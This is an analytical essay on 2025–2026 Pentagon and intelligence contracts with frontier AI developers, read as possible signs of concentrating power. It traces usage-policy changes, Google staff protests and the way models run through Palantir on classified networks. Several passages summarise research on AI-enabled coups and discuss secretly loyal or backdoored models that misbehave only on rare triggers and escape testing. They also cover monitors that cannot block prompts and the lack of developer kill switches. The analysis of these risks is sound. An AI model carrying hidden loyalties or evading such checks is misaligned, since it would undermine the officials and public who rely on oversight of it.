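# Defense and intelligence contracts with frontier AI developers as a sign of concentrating power

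## What would a merger of state and AI developer power look like?

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The companies agreed to build prototype tools for uses including combat, intelligence and logistics. Armed forces routinely buy technology from private firms, and these agreements may have been ordinary purchases. They may also have been an early sign that the people who command the armed forces and the people who control the strongest AI are pooling their power, or that one group is gaining power over the other. How could an outsider tell which it is?

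### The parties

Most people call the Department of Defense the Pentagon, after its headquarters, and the administration has called it the Department of War since September 2025. Pete Hegseth runs it as secretary, and Under Secretary Emil Michael is its chief technology officer. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for speeding up its use of data and AI, made the awards. CDAO (2025) announced them as part of a "commercial-first approach", which in practice means adapting models the companies already sell.

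The intelligence agencies are customers too. Some, such as the Central Intelligence Agency, are separate from the Pentagon, but others belong to it, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and protects American government ones.

The sellers are frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes Claude; Google makes Gemini; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, makes Grok. Officials regard them as more than ordinary vendors. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Michael, the Pentagon's CTO, counts at least four "national champions" in American AI and expects them to invest a combined trillion dollars over the next several years.

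### What counts as concentrated power

Power is concentrated when a small group gains control over others and elections, legislatures, courts or rivals can no longer effectively check that control. A president with a large army is powerful, but if voters can remove him and judges can overrule him, his power is not concentrated in this sense.

Some definitions of concentrated power are much stricter. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist. They call a concentration of power "extreme" only if AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement entrenches itself so that nobody can reverse it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a starker end state, in which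 a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. A handful of prototype contracts falls far short of both descriptions. Such contracts could still weaken one of the checks against these outcomes, and Stead and Hobbs call the later quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon a "warning shot".

A concentration signal is an observable event that is more likely if power is concentrating than if it is not. One example is a general cancelling an election. Military truck purchases don't count, because militaries buy trucks under every kind of government.

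### Why armies and AI developers in particular

Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on rulers throughout history. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, builds its argument on this. The report was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson applied the point to the United States in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He said that American military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so a president who wanted their help in breaking the law would have a very hard time getting it. If AI systems took over these people's work, the check would survive only if someone built it into the systems.

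Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three ways this could go wrong, one of which is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders. This could happen without anyone plotting it. A demand that military systems obey the head of state sounds reasonable, since the head of state is usually the lawful commander of the armed forces. Designers under pressure to deploy quickly may never settle what a system should do when an order conflicts with the law. Even careful designers would struggle, because a system would sometimes have to judge for itself whether an order is legal. It therefore matters somewhat whether a contract allows a model to decline a military user's request, even though that term looks minor.

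Another danger is hidden loyalty, where an AI appears to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests. The three authors think executives at a leading developer are the most likely to be responsible. In April 2025 they judged such deception basic and easy to discover, and inserting it would have taken a lot of technical work by staff who might notice. If AI did that work instead, fewer people would be in a position to notice. The military might also lack the skill to find the problem, especially if the supplier's own models were better than anything the inspectors had. Pentagon officials have a similar worry. According to Fortune (2026), Michael raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model" and leave it useless to the military.

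The remaining danger is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, which could arise even if the armed forces never adopted AI. Rising costs could leave only one or two developers at the frontier. Within a developer, executives or senior officials could cite security to reserve the strongest models for themselves, while staff and the public get weaker ones. Whoever held the strongest models would have better help with strategy, persuasion and hacking than any opponent.

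All of this depends, as the paper states, on AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the two dangers about loyalty also require AI to be working inside governments and armies, and defense contracts put it there. The argument is also weaker if power stays spread out, and 80,000 Hours lists several ways that might happen: more companies could reach the frontier, self-improving AI might never produce runaway progress or might not sustain it, and competition could make strong models available to everyone. So the case for watching contracts signed in 2025 rests mostly on the habits and rules they set before more capable systems arrive.

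### Four readings

Four accounts of the relationship compete. They differ most in what happens when somebody refuses.

| Reading | Who can refuse whom | Which outside checks survive |
|---|---|---|
| Routine procurement | Either side can walk away and lose only the deal | Courts, Congress, the press and rival suppliers all keep their force |
| State command | The government can refuse the developer; the developer refuses at its peril | Courts, Congress and voters may still restrain the government, but developers no longer do |
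| Supplier leverage | The developer can refuse the government, which cannot afford to leave | Checks on officials remain, but they reach the company only weakly |
| Fusion | Either could refuse, but the leaders on both sides have little reason to | Courts, legislators and rivals all lose force, because each side helps the other get past them |

On the **routine procurement** reading, the government buys AI as it buys other technology. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued for much of this view in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier on Security, March 2026). Anthropic had just lost its government business because it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On the surface, they wrote, this was "a normal day at the procurement office", with companies deciding whether to meet the Pentagon's requirements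 and the Pentagon deciding whom to buy from. They were relaxed about this because they thought the leading models were nearly interchangeable. Users prefer the best model to a lower-ranked one only about six times in ten, and the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's help.

If they are right, a developer that rejects the government's terms should lose only the contract. The government should be able to change suppliers without much disruption, and regulators should treat developers the same whether or not they work for the military. Some of the evidence fits these predictions. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the Pentagon now offers its staff models from three competing developers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a government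 that had intimidated every developer into complying would also have several suppliers.

In the **state command** reading, the government can make developers serve its purposes and punish those that refuse. Schneier and Sanders thought the dispute went beyond ordinary procurement at one point, when Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and the government had previously applied it only to foreign companies. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that his declaration was so broad that it could only be "a power play aimed at destroying the company". The administration had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel Anthropic's cooperation. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the government would be excluding the company as a danger while also treating it as too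 valuable to lose.

If this reading is right, penalties will reach a developer's other customers, officials will start to control products they are not buying, and other developers will accept terms they used to reject after seeing a competitor punished. There is some evidence of control over products. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the government directed a temporary restriction on public access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, and finds that nobody could say clearly who had the authority to decide. It calls the wider trend soft nationalization, in which developers stay in private hands but take on reporting duties and security clearances and give the government priority in a crisis.

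Congress passes laws, Michael told reporters in February 2026, and for one company to add its own rules on top "is not democratic". On this view, a government that overrules a contractor is protecting voters' authority. The definition of power concentration supports him up to a point, because it excludes state command that courts and voters can still check. How worrying state command is therefore depends on whether those checks hold, and so far the results are mixed. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that a federal judge in California had found Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk to be "unlawful retaliation". Four weeks later, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reported that a federal appeals court had ruled for the Pentagon. Judges were able to hear Anthropic's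 complaint, which they could not have done if power had already concentrated, but the appeals ruling makes it riskier for the next developer to refuse the Pentagon.

**Supplier leverage** is the reverse case, in which the government depends so heavily on a developer that the developer can shape what the government does. In a post that Deseret News (2026) quoted, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. If he was right, we would expect the government to keep using a supplier whose terms it has publicly rejected, to let deadlines for replacing that supplier slip, and to go easy on the company elsewhere for fear of losing its service.

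Some of this happened. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in late February 2026 but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Fortune found the military still using them to help identify targets in the war on Iran. According to The Cairo Review, reports emerged in early June that the NSA, a Pentagon agency, was using Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model withheld from general release, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, even though the Pentagon had declared the company a security risk. Anthropic's leverage was limited, however. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the replacement was almost complete, about a month after Trump's deadline. A supplier that its customer can replace in seven months can cause delay and expense but can hardly dictate policy.

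In the **fusion** reading of these contracts, government and developer leaders pool their power, and outside checks on both weaken. The theory behind it appears in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether Western countries should merge their most advanced AI work into a single project. A government has limited attention, so the fewer AI projects there are, the more closely it will work with each. Working closely gives a project access to government resources beyond AI and makes the government and the project less independent of each other. Having several projects leaves more centers of power that can expose or resist one another.

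In a merger, the same leaders would hold authority in both the government and the AI companies. The government would shield its partners from lawsuits, regulators and competitors, and the partners would give its leaders capabilities that Congress and the courts could not get or inspect. Shared ownership is a more doubtful sign. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times story that Altman had floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving the government a five percent stake. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) found no such talks between the administration and Anthropic. A stake of that size would give officials an interest in the companies' success, which would suggest more than routine procurement. But a government that controlled the companies could also demand a stake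 in return for good treatment, and a public fund that held the shares could spread the profits of AI more widely. The open quarrel with Anthropic is better evidence, and it points away from a merger, at least with that company, because partners who have pooled their power do not usually sue each other.

The government might command one developer while depending on another, and one relationship can turn into the other. According to the Cairo Review, if frontier models become central to cyber operations or targeting, the state will demand guaranteed access and the right to override the developer. The developer's leverage as a supplier would then lead the state to take command of it.

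### Why the contracts alone prove little

All four readings predict contracts equally well, so the existence of a contract is no reason to favour any of them. An ordinary buyer signs to get a useful product, a commanding buyer signs to put its demands in writing, and a dependent government signs because it has no alternative. A state and developer that have merged still need paperwork to move money.

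*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents. It quotes Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, as saying that the developers' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Such close collaboration may be a good reason to object to the work, but it is a weaker sign of concentrating power, because anyone who builds a prototype for a demanding customer works closely with that customer.

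How Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, got the documents is more informative. It had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and many of the pages arrived heavily redacted, but the suit did produce them. Congress has begun to seek more disclosure. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described an October proposal that would have the defense secretary set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Most bills fail, so this one's failure would be weak evidence of a merger, but a joint effort by the Pentagon and the developers to block it would be much stronger evidence.

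## How did AI developers come to allow military work?

The contracts of July 2025 fit all four readings about equally well, but the policy changes that led to them may fit some readings better than others. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Meta still banned military use of their models, Google still pledged not to build weapons, and Anthropic prohibited battlefield applications. Between January 2024 and February 2025, all four companies dropped these limits or made exceptions to them. If officials forced these changes, that would support the state command reading, but if the companies made them voluntarily to win customers, it looks much more like ordinary business.

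Most of these limits were in usage policies, which are a developer's published rules on what customers may do with its models. Google's promise instead restricted what Google itself would build.

### What Google's staff could block in 2018

Google made that promise after its employees protested its work for the Pentagon. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes as an initiative to get technology firms to help generate targets and other battlefield intelligence. Google was the main industry partner and supplied AI that analyzed drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the following month. Google gave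 in and confirmed that it would not renew the contract. It published a set of AI principles days later, AP reported.

In those principles, Google said it would not build weapons or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, so the company never promised to stay out of defense work.

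The staff did not stop Maven either. Palantir, a data analytics company, quickly took over Google's contract, and the project grew into the targeting platform that Palantir now licenses to the military. The employees kept Google out of one kind of work for a while. That modest power matters because Forethought's argument about coups rests on the reluctance of people whose labor a leader needs, and Google's engineers were such people in 2018.

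### Four changes in thirteen months

OpenAI was the first to change its policy, and it did so quietly. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version told users not to harm themselves or others, gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, and no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the change two days later. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the edit only as making the rules clearer and more specific to each service.

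A spokesperson first told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply, then added that it also wanted to pursue some national security work. According to the fuller statement in Army Technology, OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed this. The national security work is the more believable reason for the change, because OpenAI could have made its policy easier to read without deleting the plainest prohibition in it, and its partnership with a Pentagon agency gave it an obvious motive to delete it.

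Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, noticed that OpenAI's policy had shifted from safety to legality. The old text banned military work, while the new one emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law, which permits much of warfare. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought a ban limited to weapons might let OpenAI support the command systems around them.

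In June 2024 Anthropic took a different route, keeping its bans but letting itself waive them. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had prohibited designing or using weapons, gathering information on people to track or target them, and "battlefield management applications". It had no general provision for government contracts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 6, allowed contracts with certain governments to "tailor use restrictions to that customer’s public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judged the safeguards adequate.

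Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* set out the first exceptions to the company's usage policy. Selected agencies could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence where the law authorized it. Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, exposing secret attempts at influence or sabotage, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomacy to work. The restrictions on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious hacking stayed in place. Anthropic said it made the exceptions because governments have unique needs, missions and legal powers. Intelligence agencies routinely track people without their consent, which the ordinary policy forbids.

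The wording on weapons also changed slightly. Under the 2023 policy, customers could not "utilize" weapons. The 2024 policy prohibited producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing them, but didn't mention using them. The omission may have been careless drafting, since Anthropic's announcement still described a ban on use. The current policy is stricter than both earlier versions.

Meta opened Llama, its family of open-weight models, to American defense agencies and their contractors in November 2024. Mark Zuckerberg had hinted at the move on an earnings call the week before, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* pointed out that Llama's policy prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta kept almost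 the same wording in its 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, so the American military's permission is not in the published policy.

Meta's reason for allowing military work was competition with China. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the world would probably settle on one standard for open models whether or not the United States took part, and that China was investing heavily to get ahead. He said the countries deploying the models were responsible for using them ethically and lawfully. The work he described ranged from routine tasks, such as condensing aircraft maintenance documents, to work closer to combat, such as the data company Scale AI's adaptation of Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

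Google was the last to change its policy, removing the list of things it won't build from its *AI Principles* on February 4, 2025. Two of the four old prohibitions survive in a softer form. Google will go ahead where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and it will use oversight to keep its work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google dropped its specific promises on weapons and surveillance, which is a big change because international law permits most weapons.

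In Google's *Responsible AI*, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and senior vice president James Manyika explained the change by citing a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". They said that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. They didn't mention the promises Google was dropping. Fortune (2025) reported that when a news agency asked about those promises, a spokesperson referred it to the same post. Senator Markey's office later wrote to Google to complain that the replacement language was vague.

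### Why the companies moved

Money alone can't explain why AI developers came to allow military work when they did. Soon after OpenAI's edit, Palazzolo noted in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change could let the company into the lucrative defense market, but the Pentagon was also rich in 2018, when Google walked away from some of its business. By 2024 the developers had something new to sell, and officials had begun to show interest. In 2023 Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, told a conference that large language models could be useful across the department. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency speculated openly about using ChatGPT to help its analysts. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks was keen on AI too, though she cautioned in November 2023 that most products weren't yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical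 principles.

In the first three cases, the companies were mostly answering existing demand rather than positioning themselves for future sales, since each change involved specific users. For OpenAI, the user was DARPA. Anthropic announced its exceptions together with Claude's arrival in Amazon's online marketplace for the intelligence agencies. Meta named fourteen partners, some of which were already building on Llama. Still, little large-scale buying had begun, and OpenAI edited its page eighteen months before the July 2025 agreements.

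Google seems more like a company preparing for military work, since it named no customer and its Pentagon agreement followed five months later. But it was already growing close to the Pentagon again in 2021, according to Wired, and it went on to win a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract.

Rivalry with China explains the changes less well. Only Meta and Google gave international competition as a reason, ten and thirteen months after OpenAI's change. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention it when they announced their own changes, though they may have had it in mind. By 2026 OpenAI was making the argument too, warning in its principles for national security partnerships that the balance of power could shift against democracies if they lack advanced AI while authoritarian states have it. The argument seems to have become more popular after the rules began to change, as one would expect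 if it were a justification rather than a cause, though sincere beliefs can spread in the same way.

There is little sign of government pressure in this period. Three of the four changes happened under President Biden, and the public record shows officials expressing interest but not making threats like those the Trump administration made against Anthropic in 2026. Google's change is more ambiguous, since it came weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration and could have been a gesture to the new president. Private pressure would not show up in a policy page, so none of this refutes the state command reading. Under that reading, though, threats should come before compliance, and the companies loosened their rules one to two years before any public threat.

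The order of events is also consistent with competitive pressure. OpenAI changed its policy first, Anthropic followed five months later, Meta five months after that, and Google three months after Meta. Once one leading developer was available to the military, a rival that stayed out gave up business without keeping AI away from the armed forces, as Google had already found with Palantir. However, none of the companies cited a rival's policy as its reason, and all four might well have responded to the same customer at about the same time without influencing each other. Google's late change may point to competitive pressure, because it had the most to lose by going first. It had made the most explicit promise, and its employees had forced management to back down once before.

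The most likely explanation is that the developers wanted the business, officials had shown interest, and each company that relaxed its rules made it easier for the next to do the same. This is what one would expect from routine procurement. But the changes had a lasting effect on how companies could refuse military work. A company whose rules exclude all military work can turn the Pentagon down without discussing any particular use. After the changes, a company had to base its refusal on narrower limits and defend each one.

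### The protests of 2026

Google's staff tried again when the company was negotiating to put Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks. On April 27, 2026, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The employees were concerned that AI systems "can centralize power" and that they make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

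The Google researchers' most practical argument was that Google would be unable to monitor what the military did with its model, because classified networks are cut off from the outside. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* summarized the letter as arguing that "trust us" would then be the only protection against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

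About a thousand people had signed the letter by early May, but Google made the deal anyway, with no visible concession to them. Biddle lists Google with OpenAI and xAI among the developers that agreed to work on classified networks after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

Several factors may explain why a protest at Google worked in 2018 but failed in 2026. An interviewee in Fortune (2026) said that Google had learned from Maven and cracked down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organize. She added that technology workers had never been especially well organized, because their employers have usually treated them well. The 2026 protest was also smaller than the one in 2018, when thousands signed a petition and dozens quit. Management also had more to lose by giving way, because Maven was a single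 contract, whereas by April 2026 Google had already supplied Gemini to some three million Pentagon personnel.

Of everything that changed between 2018 and 2026, the weakening of staff opposition bears most directly on concentrated power. Employees who have lost their means of organizing will need much longer to recover them than a company needs to put a sentence back into its policy. However, one failed letter is weak evidence that employees have lost their influence for good, and researchers whom every developer wants to hire can still threaten to leave.

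### Whom a published policy binds

A developer's published usage policy may not govern the government, the customer that matters most here, because the policy binds customers through the contracts they agree to. For instance, Anthropic's terms for government buyers who purchase Claude through a reseller require them to follow the usage policy. If an agency negotiates different terms, those apply instead. The table shows what each company's published rules still forbid and how far a government customer can depart from them.

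| Developer | What the published rules forbid | What a government customer can get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing, procuring or using weapons; national security, intelligence or police work without OpenAI's approval | Case-by-case exceptions, which may require written terms |
| Anthropic | Designing weapons; software for targeting or fire control; arming drones; battlefield management; tracking people without consent | A contract with restrictions tailored to the agency |
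| Meta (Llama 4) | Military, warfare and espionage uses; developing weapons | The access for US agencies and contractors that Meta announced in 2024 |
| Google (*AI Principles*) | No named application, though separate product terms ban illegal use | No ban on weapons or surveillance remains to be waived |

OpenAI's approval requirement is fairly recent. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* applied it to national security and intelligence work, and the version in force since November 20, 2026 extends it to law enforcement work.

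A company's contract can differ widely from its policy. OpenAI's policy bans using its services for weapons, but its February 2026 agreement allows the Pentagon to use its system "for all lawful purposes". The contract language, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, also sets conditions on autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions.

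OpenAI's national security principles are closer to the contract than to the policy. They exclude mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, and any attempt to evade the law or oversight, but they do not categorically exclude targeting or offensive operations. In the principles, OpenAI also concedes that giving any government powerful AI "risks concentrating power". It now requires all customers to respect its limits on surveillance and the use of force. OpenAI can revise its published rules alone, but changing a signed contract normally requires both parties to agree, so whether the newer rules bind the Pentagon depends on what the contract says about later changes.

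Anthropic's published rules have prohibited battlefield management since 2023. Yet in 2026 it defended only its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the military was using Claude to help identify targets in Iran. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's contract had already relaxed much of the published policy.

Small differences in wording also matter. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* relayed a comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's surveillance rules in 2025. OpenAI restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow legally authorized monitoring, while Anthropic's restrictions had fewer exceptions.

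Even where a policy does apply, outsiders can seldom tell whether anyone enforces it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined ten leading developers and found that all of them published what they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* criticized other developers for relying primarily on usage policies in national security work and claimed that OpenAI's own contract offered better safeguards. The criticism is fair, though OpenAI had an interest in making the comparison because it had just signed a deal that a competitor had refused.

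## What do the partnerships with defense firms do?

A developer can enforce its usage policy only if it can see what customers do with its model or can cut them off. It can usually do both when customers reach the model over the internet. But the military's most sensitive work runs on closed networks, and frontier models first reached those networks inside the software of established defense contractors. The partnerships with these contractors determined who could monitor and restrict the models' use well before the agreements of July 2025.

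### Why developers went through contractors

Claude was available for classified work about eight months before Anthropic had a direct agreement with CDAO. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that American defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, which ran on Amazon's cloud service (AWS). Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the 2025 agreement as the company's first direct one with CDAO.

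Anthropic needed help because approvals for classified work take a long time. A supplier must have a security clearance for the company and for the employees who handle secrets. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

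The computers need approval too. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's information technology, grades cloud services by "impact level". Under DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, Level 2 covers information cleared for public release, Levels 4 and 5 cover more sensitive unclassified material, and Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, a Level 6 service must run on dedicated machines in facilities approved for classified data. DISA approves each cloud service separately, so a company can't simply extend one service's approval to another.

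In 2024 Palantir and AWS were among the few companies with Level 6 accreditation. AWS holds it for its Secret Region, which consists of separate data centers for classified work. Claude received its own authorization in June 2025, but only up to Level 5. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that agencies could access Claude through another Amazon cloud for Top Secret material, which is above every level on this scale.

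Contractors also know how to sell to the government. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) observed that companies that had already mastered public-sector contracting requirements had a head start. The military was already using Palantir's software, and adding a model to it is much easier than persuading the Pentagon to approve and buy a new system. Small suppliers have long worked under larger contractors for similar reasons, so using a middleman looks like routine procurement.

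### One request, from the screen to the model and back

An intelligence analyst might want to know whether the vehicles that drones spotted overnight belong to a single enemy unit. She could type the question into an assistant in Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that grew out of Project Maven. At this point, the limits on her are the usual military ones, set by her permissions, orders and superiors.

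Her question then passes to Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects Maven to language models and can send the model relevant military data along with the question. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (Mathews, 2026). Palantir's *AIP architecture* lists tools for observing and evaluating AI agents as they work. Palantir and its military customer are therefore much better placed than the model's developer to see how people use the model, and they can restrict which models and data each user can access.

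AIP sends the prompt to a copy of the model in a classified cloud. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* quotes Anthropic's head of public sector, who described some of these clouds as "air-gapped" (cut off from outside networks) and said that third-party defense contractors operate them. The cloud operator's ability to take the machines offline doesn't let the developer see the traffic. Palantir's *AIP security and privacy* tells customers that employees of outside model services cannot read prompts or answers, and that the services discard the data once the model has replied.

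Next the model answers or refuses. Refusal is the developer's only restriction that can still take effect at the moment of use, because the developer trained it into the model. Anthropic built Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, to refuse less often than the commercial version. Claude Gov also comes with a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

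The answer returns through AIP to the analyst, who can ignore it, check it or act on it. How much human judgment follows depends on how the military sets up the software. Palantir representatives told the defense publication Janes in May 2026 that parts of the platform could be automated to the point where a person only approves the target and the system connects sensor to weapon (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*).

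In a March 2026 memo, Pentagon Under Secretary Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told a federal appeals court it had no "kill switch" and could not see what its deployed models were doing. In the parallel case in California, the government did not dispute the evidence for this. A deployed Claude model doesn't change. To alter its behavior, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving. The judge called the usage policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means.

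This is strong evidence against one version of supplier leverage, in which a developer watches the military's operations and shuts off the model when it disapproves. It is weaker evidence against hidden loyalty, because anything a developer secretly trained into a model would arrive with the model and would not need a remote connection. The Pentagon tests new Claude models with prompts that imitate real work and compares the results with earlier models and human answers. These tests should expose a model that performs badly, but they could miss one that misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger. The government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so buying from another developer would not remove the problem.

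The arrangement also leaves developers dependent on contractors to learn how their own models are used. Soon after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic and Palantir staff talked at a regular meeting. According to a defense official whom Albergotti interviewed, a Palantir executive concluded from it that Anthropic disapproved of Claude's use in the raid, and reported this to the Pentagon. Anthropic called the account false and said it had held only routine technical discussions with its partners. Michael later cited an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor when he defended designating the company a supply chain risk. Other developers have a reason not to ask how their models are used if asking can damage the relationship.

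### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System shows what the partnerships can produce when they work. The most detailed public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The software gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the American military command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, put a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select one and compare the aircraft or weapons that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result.

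Before Maven, staff did this work across eight or nine systems and moved information between them by hand. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which CSIS says is ten times as many as had been possible without it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed as well as a team of more than 2,000 had in the Iraq war.

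The smaller team matters more for concentration of power than the faster strikes do, because 20 people are easier to select for loyalty than 2,000. But the comparison covers only the targeting team, and pilots, commanders and lawyers may still object to a strike. The result for the smaller team also comes from an exercise, which is easier than a war.

Frontier AI developers probably contributed little to that reduction. Most of the exercises took place before Claude entered classified networks in November 2024, so the reduction must have come mainly from computer vision and from putting all the data in one place. Language models let Maven's users ask questions about documents they upload, build assistants that draw on military data, and create small programs without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that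 language models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts work out what an enemy intends.

Estimates of how much this matters vary a lot. An anonymous official at the same agency said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Albergotti, who had talked to people at Palantir, estimated that language models make up only 10 to 20 percent of a typical custom application and thought Claude had played no meaningful part in capturing Maduro. Both could be right, since a small component can speed up a slow step. But the fivefold figure is weak evidence because it comes from one unnamed official.

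Taxpayers paid for Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform, as Toh and Mullins point out. CDAO has paid for the military's licenses, and in September 2025 the Marine Corps bought a license that gives every Marine access, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). By March 2026 every combatant command, the regional and functional headquarters that run American operations, was using the system. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. If Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months, it had reached roughly 80,000 by May 2026.

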